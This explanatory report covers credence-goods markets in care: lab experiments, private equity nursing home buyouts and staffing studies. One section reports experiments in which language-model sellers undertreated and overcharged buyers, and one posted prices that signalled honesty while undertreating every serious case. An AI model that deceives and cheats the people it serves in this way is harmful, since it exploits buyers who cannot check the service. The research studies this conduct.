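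Dulleck and colleagues suggest some reasons why dentists overtreat while laboratory sellers undertreat. In medicine, someone other than the seller often sets the prices, and an insurer pays, so patients worry less about unnecessary treatment. A doctor who is unsure of the diagnosis and fears a lawsuit will also err on the side of doing more. A nursing home on a flat daily rate looks more like the laboratory, but undercover patients can't easily check whether it undertreats, because an actor who can fake chest pain for a ten-minute visit can't keep up a pretense of dementia for two years.

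### AI sellers and AI buyers

Erlei had the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet play all eight roles in a single round of the game. The sellers' instructions gave them either no objective or one of three: their own profit, equal payoffs for seller and buyer, or the largest combined payoff. Erlei simulated 40 markets for each version of the instructions under each rule.

Every buyer traded under liability, but no buyer approached a seller in the 320 markets without it, half of which had no rules and half of which had verifiability. Sellers charged too much, and buyers assumed, often correctly, that sellers would cheat when it was profitable. With no rules, sellers pursuing their own profit always undertreated and overcharged, and sellers with no stated objective often cheated too. Sellers with the other two objectives were mostly honest in these markets, but buyers couldn't see a seller's objective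 and avoided them as well.

Liability did not determine how buyers and sellers split the income. Sellers that maximised the combined payoff overcharged 92% of the time, since a higher price moves money from buyer to seller without changing the total. Buyers kept 36% of the income in those markets, compared with half when sellers pursued their own profit and 65% when sellers aimed for equal payoffs. An objective that prevents undertreatment can still be expensive for whoever pays.

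The 320 failed markets are weaker evidence than they sound, because they come from one model repeatedly answering nearly the same question. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.1, running 50 one-round markets for each combination. With no rules, buyers again stayed out of the market unless sellers maximised the combined payoff. Those sellers posted prices of about 2 and 6, and so earned nothing.

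With verifiability, all buyers using the newer model, GPT-5.1, traded with sellers that had no stated objective and charged about 4 and 7. Those prices gave the sellers a reason to undertreat, and they did, so a purchase was worth 5 − 4 = 1 on average, less than staying away. Sellers pursuing their own profit posted prices of about 5 and 9, with the equal markups that theory recommends as a signal of honesty, and attracted no buyers. The complete absence of trade without liability is therefore partly specific to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-5.1 buyers traded more, but they responded to low prices and ignored the incentives those prices gave sellers.

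Erlei and Meub also ran 16-round markets, 15 for each combination. Prices fell quickly, and with no rules and self-interested sellers, almost every buyer was trading from round four. The sellers kept undertreating nearly everyone. If all buyers trade and all get the cheap treatment, the game produces 3 per buyer instead of the possible 6. That is 32% of the possible gain over the 1.6 for staying away, and markets with self-interested sellers averaged about 31%. Nearly all of the improvement on the one-round game came from more buyers trading.

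Being able to recognise sellers lowered buyers' earnings in some markets and raised them in others. In markets with no rules and self-interested sellers, the four buyers together earned $160 over 16 rounds when they couldn't tell sellers apart and $55 when they could. They would have earned $102 by staying out of the market. With sellers that had no stated objective, recognition raised buyers' earnings from $103 to $184.

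The AI sellers were more extreme than the students of 2011. When competing with no rules, student sellers undertreated 73% of big problems, while AI sellers undertreated almost all or almost none, depending on their objective. Trade was also more concentrated among AI sellers. A typical active seller served about three of the four buyers, compared with one and a half among students. The two unselfish objectives brought markets to 83% and 88% of the possible gains, but sellers that maximised the combined payoff usually lost money, which no real provider could keep doing. Under verifiability, sellers earned the most when they aimed for equal payoffs.

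It is unclear how far the cheating would carry over to AI in care. A model that undertreats after being told to care only about its own payoff is doing what the experimenter asked. The sellers given no objective are more interesting, but they were told in deliberately neutral language to find a strategy for a game between "Player A" and "Player B". The prompt for a night rota would show that frail people were involved, and the model might behave better. A manager would also give it an objective, perhaps indirectly, as a target for staff hours. The simulations are fairly good evidence that the same model can be honest or dishonest depending on one line of instructions that the buyer never sees.

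### AI sellers and human buyers

Erlei also ran the game with people. About 300 sellers and 300 buyers, all US adults recruited online, played one round under each rule. Roughly two thirds of buyers traded with no rules or with verifiability, and nearly 80% did under liability. About 30% of sellers intended to cheat at least one buyer. These sellers were considerably more honest than the students, although the game was almost the same, so the cheating rate in one experiment is a poor guide to the rate elsewhere. The effects of the rules seem more consistent across experiments. Liability helped in both, and verifiability made little difference to the online players, much as it had to students facing a single seller.

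Three further groups of about 200 buyers faced Claude sellers instructed to maximise the earnings of the human they played for. One version of the seller had only the rules of the game. The second also had data from 300 AI-only markets in its instructions, and the third had data from 300 human markets instead. When no rules constrained the sellers, between 44% and 50% of buyers approached an AI seller, compared with 66% when the sellers were human. Under liability, the difference disappeared.

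Buyers were right to be wary of the AI sellers, which, with no rules, gave everyone the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one. Compared with the human market, each group of four buyers lost a total of 4.5 to 8.9, while the sellers gained 1.2 to 6.0. Sellers therefore had a reason to adopt the AI even though it made the market as a whole poorer. Liability prevented this overall loss, but in two of the three versions buyers still lost 3.3 and sellers gained about 6.6, because the AI charged more. In the third version, which used data from AI-only markets, prices were lower and buyers gained 2.9.

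The most worrying result came from the version with human data under verifiability. It copied the human habit of posting equal markups, with prices of 4 and 8, and 67% of buyers approached it, as many as approached human sellers. It then undertreated every big problem, although it would have earned the same from honest treatment. Equal markups had been a fairly good sign of honesty among human sellers, but the AI posted them and treated buyers dishonestly. Something similar could happen with care records, because a well-written note has until now been some evidence that an attentive nurse wrote it, and a documentation tool can produce the same note after a careless shift.

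### Disclosing the AI's objective

In the last of Erlei's markets, human sellers decided whether to let the AI make their pricing and treatment decisions. Most did under every rule, and more did when they could also choose the AI's objective. They most often chose their own profit or the combined payoff, and about 20% chose equal payoffs. So a small majority gave the AI an objective that took the buyer into account.

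Erlei then varied what 610 buyers knew. Some learned which objective each AI had, and others learned only that a seller was using an AI. The table gives the results with no other rules in force. Its income column compares players' total income, including what buyers earn by staying away, with the maximum, so its percentages aren't comparable with those for the students.

| Objectives available | Buyers see the objective | Income, share of maximum | Average buyer earns | Average seller earns |
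|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller chooses | Yes | 74% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Seller chooses | No | 52% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Own profit only | Yes | 52% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Own profit only | No | 51% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

When sellers could choose an objective and buyers could see it, income rose by about 22 percentage points. When the objective was hidden, letting sellers choose a kinder one made almost no difference. Erlei puts the gain from liability at about 35 points, compared with roughly 20 from disclosure.

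Disclosing an AI's objective helped buyers because they changed their choices in response. When the objective was hidden, 53% of buyers who traded chose an AI that maximised the seller's own profit, probably because it set the lowest prices. Disclosure cut that share to 11% and raised the share choosing an AI that maximised the combined payoff from 20% to 58%. In markets where the only AI available was the one that maximised the seller's profit, disclosure helped buyers by leading them to switch to human sellers or leave the market. Care home residents can seldom switch or leave, so they would probably benefit less unless someone with more freedom, such as the payer, acted on the information.

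Sellers earned the most, 1.9, with a selfish AI whose objective buyers couldn't see (bottom row). Those buyers earned less than the 1.6 they would have had by staying away. Sellers are therefore unlikely to disclose a selfish objective voluntarily.

Two features of the design also make disclosure look more effective than it would be in practice. The experimenter guaranteed that each stated objective was real, whereas Erlei expects that without enforcement every seller would claim to be considerate and buyers would learn to ignore the claim. Sellers also didn't know that buyers might see their choice of objective, so nobody picked a kind-sounding one to impress them.

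### Why skilled experts may avoid an algorithm

In the experiments described so far, AI replaced the seller's judgement. It can also help sellers who want to get the diagnosis right. Erlei and Meub (2024), in *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets*, found that better experts were more reluctant to use this help, although one would expect them to welcome it.

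The first experiment had 300 online participants in groups of three experts and three buyers. One expert in each group diagnosed correctly 75% of the time and the other two only 50% of the time, no better than chance. Buyers couldn't see which expert was the more accurate one. After ten rounds, experts could pay 10 coins a round to raise their accuracy to 90%, and the buyer's price rose by the same amount. In half the groups, experts paid to improve their own skill. In the other half, they paid to rent an algorithm, which they could ignore. Buyers could see which experts had paid.

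When experts could pay for more skill, able and weak experts did so about equally often. When they could rent an algorithm instead, weak experts did so 73% of the time and able ones 45%. Erlei and Meub explain this as signalling. An able expert gains less from the algorithm, so by turning it down and charging less she can suggest to buyers that she doesn't need it. A weak expert can copy her for a while, but his mistakes eventually reveal his lower skill. Consistent with this explanation, the able experts who seldom rented also tended to post equal markups, and they attracted more buyers when they did both.

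A second experiment tested the explanation by varying how many rounds the experts had left. With many rounds left, able experts again rented less often. With only one left, when they had no time to benefit from a reputation, the difference disappeared. The difference came mainly from able experts who believed that buyers took renting as a sign of low ability.

In the first experiment, able experts who avoided the algorithm weren't necessarily making a mistake. A buyer could expect the same 57 coins from an honest able expert without it as from an honest expert who used it well, because its price cancelled out the extra accuracy. The waste came from weak experts who didn't rent it. Better diagnosis also didn't stop experts from cheating. Undertreatment fell only from 29% to 25% after the algorithm became available, and experts who rented it were about as likely as others to give the cheap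 treatment for a problem they had diagnosed as big.

It is uncertain whether care homes would behave like this. A home known for its nurses might avoid AI that families could see, for fear of looking understaffed. But families can't easily compare homes' diagnostic skill, and another home might show its sensors on tours to look modern. Staff may also have better reasons to refuse a tool than protecting their reputation, such as too many false alarms.

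### Whether people can judge AI medical advice

The market games assume that buyers can't judge what they receive. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested something close to that assumption in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, later published in *NEJM AI*. They took 150 medical questions and doctors' answers from the online service HealthTap and had a language model answer the same questions. Four physicians graded the AI answers and rated 56% as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy. In total, 300 people without medical expertise took part in three experiments.

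In the first experiment, 98 participants each read ten answers and guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written them. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for accurate AI answers and 50% for inaccurate ones, all close to chance. They were fairly confident, at around 3.9 on a scale of 1 to 5, and no less confident when they were wrong.

In the second experiment, participants who did not know the source of the answers rated accurate AI answers above doctors' answers for validity, trustworthiness and completeness. They rated inaccurate AI answers about the same as doctors' answers and said they were likely to follow them, including advice that was potentially harmful or would have sent them to a doctor needlessly. In the third experiment, participants trusted accurate AI answers more when they believed a doctor had given them. Care recipients may therefore trust AI-written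 advice more if a provider puts a nurse's name on it, whether or not the nurse has checked it.

"Inaccurate" is a little strong for some of these answers, because an answer went into the low-accuracy group if three of the four physicians marked it "maybe" and the fourth marked it correct. The doctors' answers were brief forum posts, some with typing errors, and participants found them slightly harder to understand than the AI's. A doctor talking to her own patient would presumably make a better impression.

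The 44% is out of date because the study used a language model from 2024 or earlier, and current models make fewer medical mistakes. Newer models also write at least as fluently, so readers probably have no better chance of spotting the remaining mistakes, and less reason to look for them. The participants answered a survey about strangers' questions, so their own health was not at stake. A resident with dementia would probably do no better. A relative or an aide would often have to judge the advice for her, and none of these experiments tested how well people judge care on someone else's behalf.

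## What private equity buyouts did to nursing home patients

Economists can strengthen a seller's profit motive in the laboratory by changing its payoff or instructions. A private equity buyout has a fairly similar effect on a real nursing home. The new owner has much stronger reasons to raise profits, while patients and payers know as little about the home's care as before. Gupta and colleagues (*Review of Financial Studies*, 2024) found that such buyouts raised mortality among short-stay patients. Other researchers found little harm, or harm only where homes faced weak competition.

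### What changes in a buyout

When a private equity fund buys a company with borrowed money, the company has to repay the loan. The fund usually sells the company after three to seven years, and the fund's managers keep about 20% of the rise in its value. A fund may be able to cut care at a nursing home and sell it before the home's reputation suffers, so it has less reason to protect that reputation than a family that expects to run the home for thirty years.

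The fund can also sell the buildings, for example to a real estate investment trust (a company that owns property and passes most of the rent to its shareholders). In 2007 the Carlyle Group bought HCR ManorCare, a large nursing home chain, for about $6.3 billion, roughly three quarters of it borrowed. Four years later Carlyle sold the chain's property for $6.1 billion, and the homes began paying rent. ManorCare could not keep up with its rent and interest and entered bankruptcy in 2018. Gupta and colleagues cite a *Washington Post* investigation that found care had deteriorated after the property sale. One chain's history can't show that the rent was to blame, because care might have declined under another owner too.

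### Which homes funds bought, and whom the homes then admitted

Private equity funds owned less than 1% of nursing homes in 2005 and 9% in 2015, according to NBER. Gupta and colleagues studied about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017. Funds bought 1,674 of these homes in 128 deals. The study's patient records cover 4.2 million people in traditional Medicare who entered a home after a hospital stay between 2005 and 2016, and include only each person's first stay. Half of these patients left within 27 days, so the results don't directly cover long-stay residents like the woman in the invented case.

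Private equity funds favoured large city nursing homes that already belonged to chains, had many Medicare patients and had low ratings. Such homes may have had more deaths than others even before a fund bought them.

A home can also change whom it admits. After a buyout, the share of new patients with dementia fell by 1.6 percentage points, from an average of 17%, and the shares with Alzheimer's disease and depression fell too. These patients cost more to look after, and Medicare at the time paid homes more for more minutes of physical therapy, which healthier patients tolerate better. Healthier patients are also less likely to die, so care could get worse while the home's death rate stayed the same.

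### The before-and-after comparison

To deal with the first problem, the study compares each home with its own past. Suppose that deaths among a home's patients rise from 18.0% before a buyout to 18.8% afterwards, while deaths at other for-profit homes in the area rise from 18.0% to 18.5%. The other homes show roughly what would have happened anyway, so the buyout accounts for the remaining 0.3 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. In the study's version, each patient's outcome is:

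Y = α(home) + α(area, year) + φ × PE + γ × X + ε

- Y is the outcome, such as whether the patient died during the stay or within 90 days of leaving.
- α(home) captures everything about a home that stays constant, such as its location.
- α(area, year) captures whatever affected all patients in the same area in the same year.
- PE is 1 if a private equity fund owned the home at the time and 0 otherwise, so φ is the estimated effect of the fund's ownership.
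- X contains the patient's recorded characteristics, including age, sex and 17 groups of diseases, and γ measures their influence.
- ε is everything else.

The method assumes that, without the buyouts, the acquired homes would have followed the same trend as the others. The trends looked alike before the deals, which supports the assumption but can't prove it, because a fund may choose homes where it expects a change.

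### The distance instrument

The equation can adjust only for what the records show. Two 81-year-old women with the same diagnoses may differ greatly in frailty, and a home that meets them or reads the hospital's notes may notice the difference. To get around this, the study uses where a patient lives, because that affects which home she enters but probably not how ill she is. The median patient went to a home 4.8 miles away, and about a third chose the closest one.

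For each patient, Gupta and colleagues took the distance to the nearest private equity home and subtracted the distance to the nearest other for-profit home. A patient 2 miles from the private equity home and 5 miles from the other has a difference of −3 miles. A buyout changes this difference for people nearby even if they don't move. When the difference fell by five miles, the chance of entering a private equity home rose by 2.6 percentage points, about a fifth of the average chance.

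A variable used in this way is called an instrument. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

effect of entering a bought home = difference in deaths between near and far patients ÷ difference in the share who entered a bought home

Among the half of patients who lived relatively near a private equity home, 24% entered one, compared with 4% of the other half. Suppose the death rate were 0.4 percentage points higher in the nearer half. Distance changed the kind of home entered for only 20 in 100 patients, so those 20 must account for the whole difference, and the effect on them is 0.4 ÷ 0.20 = 2 points on average. The actual calculation also includes the before-and-after comparison, so it uses changes in distance as well as differences between neighbourhoods.

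The method works only if living near a bought home affects a patient's survival solely by making her more likely to enter it. Nobody can test that fully, but several checks are reassuring. The near and far halves of the patients had almost the same average age (81.1 and 81.2), and 17% of each had dementia. Deaths from heart attacks at local hospitals did not rise when funds entered an area, so worse hospitals don't seem to explain the result. When the researchers pretended the buyouts had happened earlier than they did, the estimated effect was 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

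### What happened to patients

The table compares the two methods. Percentages in brackets are relative to the average.

| Outcome | Average | Before-and-after comparison | With the distance instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death during the stay or within 90 days | 18% | +0.3 points (2%) | +2.0 points (11%) |
| Mobility declined | 52% | +3.2 points (6%) | +1.5 points (3%) |
| Pressure ulcer developed or worsened | 8% | +0.7 points (8.5%) | No increase |
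| Pain increased | 26% | +2.7 points (10.5%) | +2.2 points (8%) |
| Amount billed for the stay | $13,100 | −2.5% | +8% |

An 11% rise in mortality is very large for a change of owner. The margin of error runs from roughly 3% to 18%, or from 1% to 21% after allowing for possible similarities in outcomes among homes in the same deal. That allowance seems sensible because five deals covered 1,038 of the 1,674 homes. Other versions of the calculation gave increases of 1.8 to 4.3 percentage points, so it is more certain that mortality rose than by how much.

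The results for mobility and pain support the mortality finding less than they seem to. In the instrumental-variable estimates, the increase in pain was not statistically significant and the decline in mobility was barely significant. Nursing homes also record these two outcomes themselves, whereas the dates of death come from Medicare's records.

Antipsychotic drugs can calm a confused patient, but they raise the risk of death in old people, and an understaffed home may use them in place of attention. In the first draft of the study, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) reported that going to a private equity home raised antipsychotic use by 50%. The 2023 revision no longer reports this estimate. In its raw figures, 9% of patients in private equity homes used antipsychotics, compared with 10% in other homes. The 50% figure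 therefore deserves little weight, although news reports from 2021 may still include it.

Gupta and colleagues estimate that private equity ownership caused about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years. They applied their instrumental-variable estimate to nearly 1.2 million patients, so the death count is as uncertain as that estimate.

### Why one estimate is 2% and the other 11%

The study gives two reasons for the gap. First, bought homes admitted healthier patients, including in ways the records don't capture, which hid some of the harm in the before-and-after comparison. Second, the instrument measures the effect only on patients whose choice of home depended on distance. These patients may be worse at judging homes, or have less help, than patients who travel further for a better one, and may suffer more as a result.

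To find out whether these patients were unusual, the researchers estimated how the effect varied with a patient's "resistance" to entering a private equity home. Resistance was low for patients who entered one even though it was relatively far away, and high for those who avoided one nearby. Mortality rose most among patients with the least resistance, while those with the most did slightly better in private equity homes. The average effect across all patients was 2.3 points, close to the 2.0 estimated with the instrument, which suggests that the patients who responded to distance were fairly typical. If so, hidden differences in health must explain most of the gap.

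This requires a lot of hidden selection. For patients who entered private equity homes, the same analysis puts the effect at 3.5 points, while the before-and-after comparison found 0.3. To explain the gap, those patients would have had to be about 3 points less likely to die than their age and diagnoses suggested. The visible changes in admissions would explain much less. Even if dementia added 20 points to a patient's risk of death, a 1.6-point drop in the share of patients with dementia would lower mortality by only about 0.3 points. Hospitals and homes do know things about patients that billing records omit, so more selection is possible, but the instrument may also overstate the harm. A true effect between 2% and 11% would fit most of the evidence.

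### Who was harmed and who was not

The absence of harm is clearest among patients with the highest resistance. Gupta and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated patients avoid harm or even benefit, while those who know less about their options are harmed. This fits the theory of credence goods, but the study did not measure what anyone knew. A patient who passes closer nursing homes to reach one bought by a private equity firm may have chosen it deliberately, or a hospital may have sent her there.

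The study also concludes that the harm fell mainly on patients who were less ill on arrival. Their mortality rose by 14% of their group's average, compared with 8% for sicker patients, but the increases in percentage points were almost the same, at 2.0 and 2.2. The estimate for the sicker group is not statistically significant, but it is also less precise because the group was much smaller, so the data don't show that sicker patients were safe.

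Buyouts had no clear effect in rural homes, in larger homes or among patients who stayed longer than the median. The last result is hard to interpret because dying shortens a patient's stay. The increase was smaller in homes that admitted many patients per bed than in those that admitted few, which may mean that well-run homes coped better with the buyout.

### Where the staff time and the money went

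After a buyout, nursing assistants' time fell by nearly 3%, or about 3.6 minutes per patient per day, which is less than one five-minute night check in the invented home. The time of licensed practical nurses, who have more training than assistants but can't manage patients independently, fell by 1.4 minutes. The time of registered nurses, the most highly trained, rose by 2.4 minutes, or 10%. The homes' total spending on nurses fell by 2% to 2.5%.

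Gupta and colleagues think the extra registered nurses helped to maintain care for sicker patients, while other patients went without assistants' help with walking, washing and using the toilet. Regulators also watch registered nurse hours closely, so those hours are hard to cut. Using earlier research on staffing and deaths, they calculate that the lost minutes would raise mortality by about 0.24 points. That is about an eighth of the 2-point increase, so most of the increase remains unexplained.

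Longer stays may also be part of the explanation. Patients at private equity homes were 4 percentage points more likely to stay beyond 15 days, but hardly more likely to stay beyond 35. Medicare pays in full for the first 20 days, so keeping a patient for a third week is profitable, but it exposes her to another week of risk from infections and falls. The instrumental-variable estimate that bills were 8% larger is consistent with this.

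After buyouts, interest payments rose by about 224% and rent by 77%, while management fees paid to the owners rose by about 6%. Reported net income did not change. The interest increase is from a low base, since homes outside private equity reported an average of about $6,000 a year. Private equity homes reported about $141,000, or roughly $3.40 per bed per day, which would have paid for about 15 minutes of a nursing assistant's work at the wages of the time. A fund can profit from fees, property sales and the eventual resale of the business even if the home's accounts show no gain.

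Cadigan, Stevenson and colleagues (2015) had also found that homes' financial health changed little after such purchases. They observed that investors chose chains that were already financially sound, possibly for their property. This weakens the argument that private equity mainly rescues homes that would otherwise fail.

Admissions to nursing homes rose by 3.3% after private equity firms bought them, even though the homes' inspection ratings fell slightly. Admissions in the surrounding market did not rise, so the homes probably took patients from competitors.

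### Studies that found little or no harm

The first national evidence came in 2008, when David Stevenson and David Grabowski compared nursing homes before and after private equity funds bought their chains and found no significant decline in quality. Some measures improved, according to Medical Xpress (2008), though Stevenson warned that many of the deals were only a few years old. One of the researchers told McKnight's, a trade publication for long-term care, that the study "was not meant to be a defense of private equity." The study used averages for whole homes, so a shift towards healthier patients could have hidden a decline.

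*Private equity ownership and nursing home quality* (Huang and Bowblis, 2018) used the same kind of distance instrument to deal with that weakness. It followed long-stay residents at 691 for-profit homes in Ohio from 2005 to 2010, with private equity deals involving five chains. Across 17 quality measures, residents of private equity homes did at least as well as residents of other for-profit homes. Correcting for who entered which home made private equity look better than in a plain comparison, whereas the correction in the national study made it look worse.

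The two results can both be true. Medicare patients on short stays bring in far more money per day, so owners have more reason to change how they select, treat and discharge these patients. Ohio may also differ from the rest of the country. But Huang and Bowblis did not study deaths, and their measures come from assessments that the homes carry out.

A later national study found that long-stay residents did worse after buyouts. *Association of Private Equity Investment in US Nursing Homes* (Braun, Jung and colleagues, 2021) compared 302 homes that funds bought between 2013 and 2017 with more than 9,500 other for-profit homes. Emergency visits that good care can largely prevent rose by 11.1% relative to the other homes, and hospital admissions of the same kind rose by 8.7%. Antipsychotic use, severe pain and pressure ulcers did not change significantly. Homes report those three outcomes themselves,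 while the figures for visits and admissions come from insurance claims and are probably more reliable. The study had no instrumental variable to correct for changes in which residents the homes admitted, and such changes could explain part of the result.

Competition may explain some of the disagreement. *Private Equity, Consumers, and Competition* (Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, 2020, later published in *Management Science*) compared staffing changes at bought homes with those at similar homes. In highly competitive markets, new owners raised registered nurses' share of staff time by about 20% and spent $2.08 more on staff per patient per day. In less competitive markets, the share rose by 8%, and cuts to other staff paid for the whole increase. The pattern held among homes bought in the same deal, so it doesn't merely reflect different funds choosing different markets.

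The same researchers studied how homes responded when the federal government began publishing star ratings in December 2008. The ratings counted registered nurse hours twice, once separately and once in the total. Homes that private equity already owned increased registered nurses' share of staff time by 1.8 percentage points more than comparable homes did. They also reduced their use of practical nurses, whose hours counted the same as those of lower-paid assistants, and their inspection results improved more. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that private equity owners respond more strongly to competition, for better or worse, and that consumers benefit where competition is strong.

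Their evidence shows that owners respond to incentives, but the benefit to patients is less certain because they measured staffing rather than survival. An owner who hires the kind of nurse that counts twice toward the score may be improving care, the score, or both. The national mortality study also does not fully fit their account. It found a larger increase in urban counties (2.6 points) than in rural ones (1.4), although cities usually offer more homes to choose from. The difference is well within the margin of error, so it is only weak evidence against their account.

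*Comparative Performance of Private Equity–Owned US Nursing Homes During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Braun, Yun and colleagues, 2020) examined 11,470 homes using reports up to July 2020. Private equity homes had recorded 79 COVID-19 deaths per 1,000 residents, and other for-profit homes 62. After adjustment for location and other characteristics, the gap shrank to about 5 deaths per 1,000 and was no longer statistically significant. The margin of error ran from 17 fewer deaths per 1,000 to 27 more, so the study could easily have missed a serious effect. Other for-profit homes were 21 percentage points more likely than private equity homes to have a week's supply of gowns, and 9 points more likely to have a week's supply of N95 masks. A study by Gandhi and his co-authors found that private equity homes did as well as others or better.

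### Other owners, and the industry's reply

All these comparisons, except parts of the COVID-19 study, are between private equity and other for-profit owners. Tradeoffs (2021), a health policy news outlet, reports that ample earlier research had found lower quality at for-profit and chain homes than at nonprofit ones, so the effects of a buyout would add to an existing gap. The cause of that gap is harder to establish, partly because chains are more likely to buy or sell homes that are already low in quality. When Grabowski and others showed this, newspapers reported that ownership changes were linked to poor quality. Liberman, in *Beyond the Title*, an article for a senior housing industry body, objected that the findings were more nuanced than the headlines.

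Evidence from outside the United States is thinner. In Britain, a member of parliament accused private equity care homes of cutting corners while their owners loaded them with debt, but this accusation does not measure the effect on patients. Research is sparse even in the United States. Orewa, Karabukayeva and colleagues (2025), in *Care or Profit?*, searched five databases for studies of private equity in nursing homes and found only 12 that met their criteria.

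Supporters of private equity argue that funds bring better managers, lawyers who can help homes comply with regulations, and money for information technology, which nursing homes have long lacked. They can point to buyouts in other industries that improved food safety in restaurants and reduced workplace accidents. California Healthline's *Congress Investigates Equity Firms' Control of Nursing Homes* reports that Congressman Dave Camp, at a 2007 House hearing, cited a Florida state report that found "no evidence" of worse care under private equity. A nursing researcher told the same hearing that funds lacked expertise and were likely to cut staff.

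Buyouts may plausibly improve management, but better management doesn't necessarily benefit patients. Gupta and colleagues found that ratings and staffing fell at homes bought by funds that specialised in health care and hardly changed at homes bought by generalist funds. The specialists presumably knew more about running a nursing home, and they may have used that knowledge to find savings. Constantine Yannelis, who co-wrote the study, told Quartz that "the incentive structure is misaligned" (*Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates*).

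Supporters' better argument against banning buyouts is that founders may build fewer homes if they can't sell to a fund, and that a buyout might benefit some homes that no fund has bought yet. The researchers accept both points and suggest changing what the government pays for, so that owners earn more when patients do well.

### What carries over to AI

The finding about specialists is probably the most relevant to AI. A tool that helps managers forecast demand, schedule staff and select patients makes them better at pursuing the goals they already have. If the home earns more by keeping patients for a third week or by refusing those with dementia, better software will help it do so. Private equity owners' response to the star ratings suggests that more capable management can also benefit patients, at least where the payer or the public rewards something patients need.

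The problem of weak information also applies to AI in care. Homes bought by private equity firms gained patients while their ratings fell, and a home that used AI to replace necessary care might do the same. If harm falls mainly on people who take the nearest bed, leaving families to compare homes' AI systems would mostly protect those who were already choosing carefully. The evidence that it does is only suggestive, because nobody measured how well the patients could choose.

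Anyone evaluating AI in care will face both of the study's selection problems. Homes that buy a system may already have better managers or more money. A system that flags risky applicants may also change whom the home admits. Falls and deaths would then decline even if care stayed the same, and the vendor could report a real drop in deaths without having improved care.

The 11% figure does not carry over to AI deployment, because a buyout changes debt, managers, staffing, admissions and length of stay together. Debt seems to matter a good deal. In the study's estimates, staff time rose slightly after a buyout at homes with few liabilities and fell at homes that owed more than about $52,000 per bed. A home that installs sensors without borrowing heavily is under less pressure to cut staff time. Even the loss of assistants' time, the change most like replacing staff with AI, accounts for only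 a small part of the estimated deaths. Measuring that loss's effect separately requires cases where staffing changed but the owner did not.

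## What changes in staffing and payment did to residents

In the mid-1990s, a new family policy reduced the number of nurses in Denmark's nursing homes by about a tenth without changing who owned the homes. Economists have used this reduction, and later changes in American payment rates and minimum wages, to estimate how staffing and money affect residents.

### Who does what, and how the hours are counted

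Nursing assistants, or aides, do most of the hands-on work. *Worker earnings, service quality, and firm profitability* (Ruffini, 2020) lists their duties as feeding, bathing and moving residents, recording vital signs, telling nurses about changes, and keeping residents company. Licensed practical nurses mostly give medicines and dress wounds. Registered nurses assess residents, plan their care, supervise the other staff and judge when someone needs a doctor, often without a doctor in the building. In the first quarter of 2026, nearly a third of American nursing homes reported no hours for a medical director, according to LTCCC (2026), an advocacy group for residents.

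Staffing is usually measured in hours per resident day, which is the total hours that registered nurses, practical nurses and aides work in a day divided by the number of residents. An hour spent typing notes counts the same as an hour spent feeding residents. AARP's *Nursing Home Quality and Safety Dashboard* gives a national average of 3.9 hours in its release for the third quarter of 2026, with 0.7 from registered nurses, 0.9 from practical nurses and 2.3 from aides. Spread evenly over 24 hours, that is one aide for about ten residents and one registered nurse for 34, though fewer staff usually work at night. The average ranges from 3.4 hours in Texas to 6.9 in Alaska.

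LTCCC calculated a lower average of 3.75 hours from payroll records for the first quarter of 2026, down from 3.78 in the second quarter of 2025. Its average probably differs from AARP's because of different data or averaging, since LTCCC found 3.90 hours in another federal file. Both organizations' averages exceed the federal minimum of 3.48 hours that CMS repealed in February 2026, according to Hireology (2026), a recruitment software company.

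LTCCC estimates that residents needed 4.97 hours of care, and that 88% of homes provided less than their own residents needed. The estimate relies on the homes' assessments of how ill their residents are. Homes can be paid more for sicker residents, so some may exaggerate how ill their residents are, which would also make the homes look more understaffed than they are.

Rural Health Research Gateway's *Changes in Staffing, Resident Health, Closure, and Financial Performance* (2026) found that from 2017 to 2022, hours per resident fell for aides and practical nurses and rose for registered nurses in both rural and urban areas. Private equity buyouts shifted staffing in the same way. CHCS, a health policy centre, warns that rules about one type of staff can draw resources away from the others.

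Comparing well-staffed homes with poorly staffed ones would not show what an extra hour of nursing achieves, because their residents differ. Very ill residents need more nurses, which makes nurses look useless or even harmful. A home with many private payers can afford more nurses, and its residents may have been healthier all their lives, which would make nurses look better than they are. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

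### Denmark's missing nurses

From 1994, Danish parents could take up to a year off work for each child aged eight or younger. The state paid them 80% of unemployment benefit, and public employers had to keep their jobs open. The government hoped that unemployed people would fill the vacancies and gain experience. *The Returns to Nursing* (Friedrich and Hackmann, 2017, working paper) showed that, among nurses with a baby under one, the share away from work rose from 3% to about 23% in a year.

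Aides also took leave, but homes replaced them with newly trained aides and people from other jobs. Homes could not replace the nurses, because nurses needed a licence and national agreements set their pay, so a home could not offer more to attract them. Homes also did not hire extra aides to make up for the missing nurses. The study therefore measures the effect of losing nurses and provides little evidence about losing aides.

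Some counties employed more nurses with young children than others, so the policy hit them harder. Friedrich and Hackmann measured this as:

exposure = (nurses with young children × share expected to take leave) ÷ all nurses

If a county's homes employed 500 nurses, 100 of whom had young children, and 8% of those 100 nurses would take leave, the county's exposure was 8 ÷ 500 = 1.6%, close to the national average for nursing homes. The researchers used the number of eligible nurses in 1993, before anyone could respond to the policy, and compared changes in more exposed counties with changes in less exposed ones. The buyout study used the same before-and-after method.

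Friedrich and Hackmann (2021), in *The Returns to Nursing*, the published version, revised some of the estimates.

| Outcome | 2017 working paper | 2021 published version |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses in nursing homes | 11% fewer | 10% fewer |
| Nurses in hospitals | 13% fewer | 15% fewer |
| Nursing home mortality at 85 and over | 13% higher | 1.9% higher for each 1% of nurses lost |
| Hospital readmissions within 30 days | 21% higher for all inpatients | Large increase for heart attack patients |
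| Hospital mortality | No clear change | No clear change |

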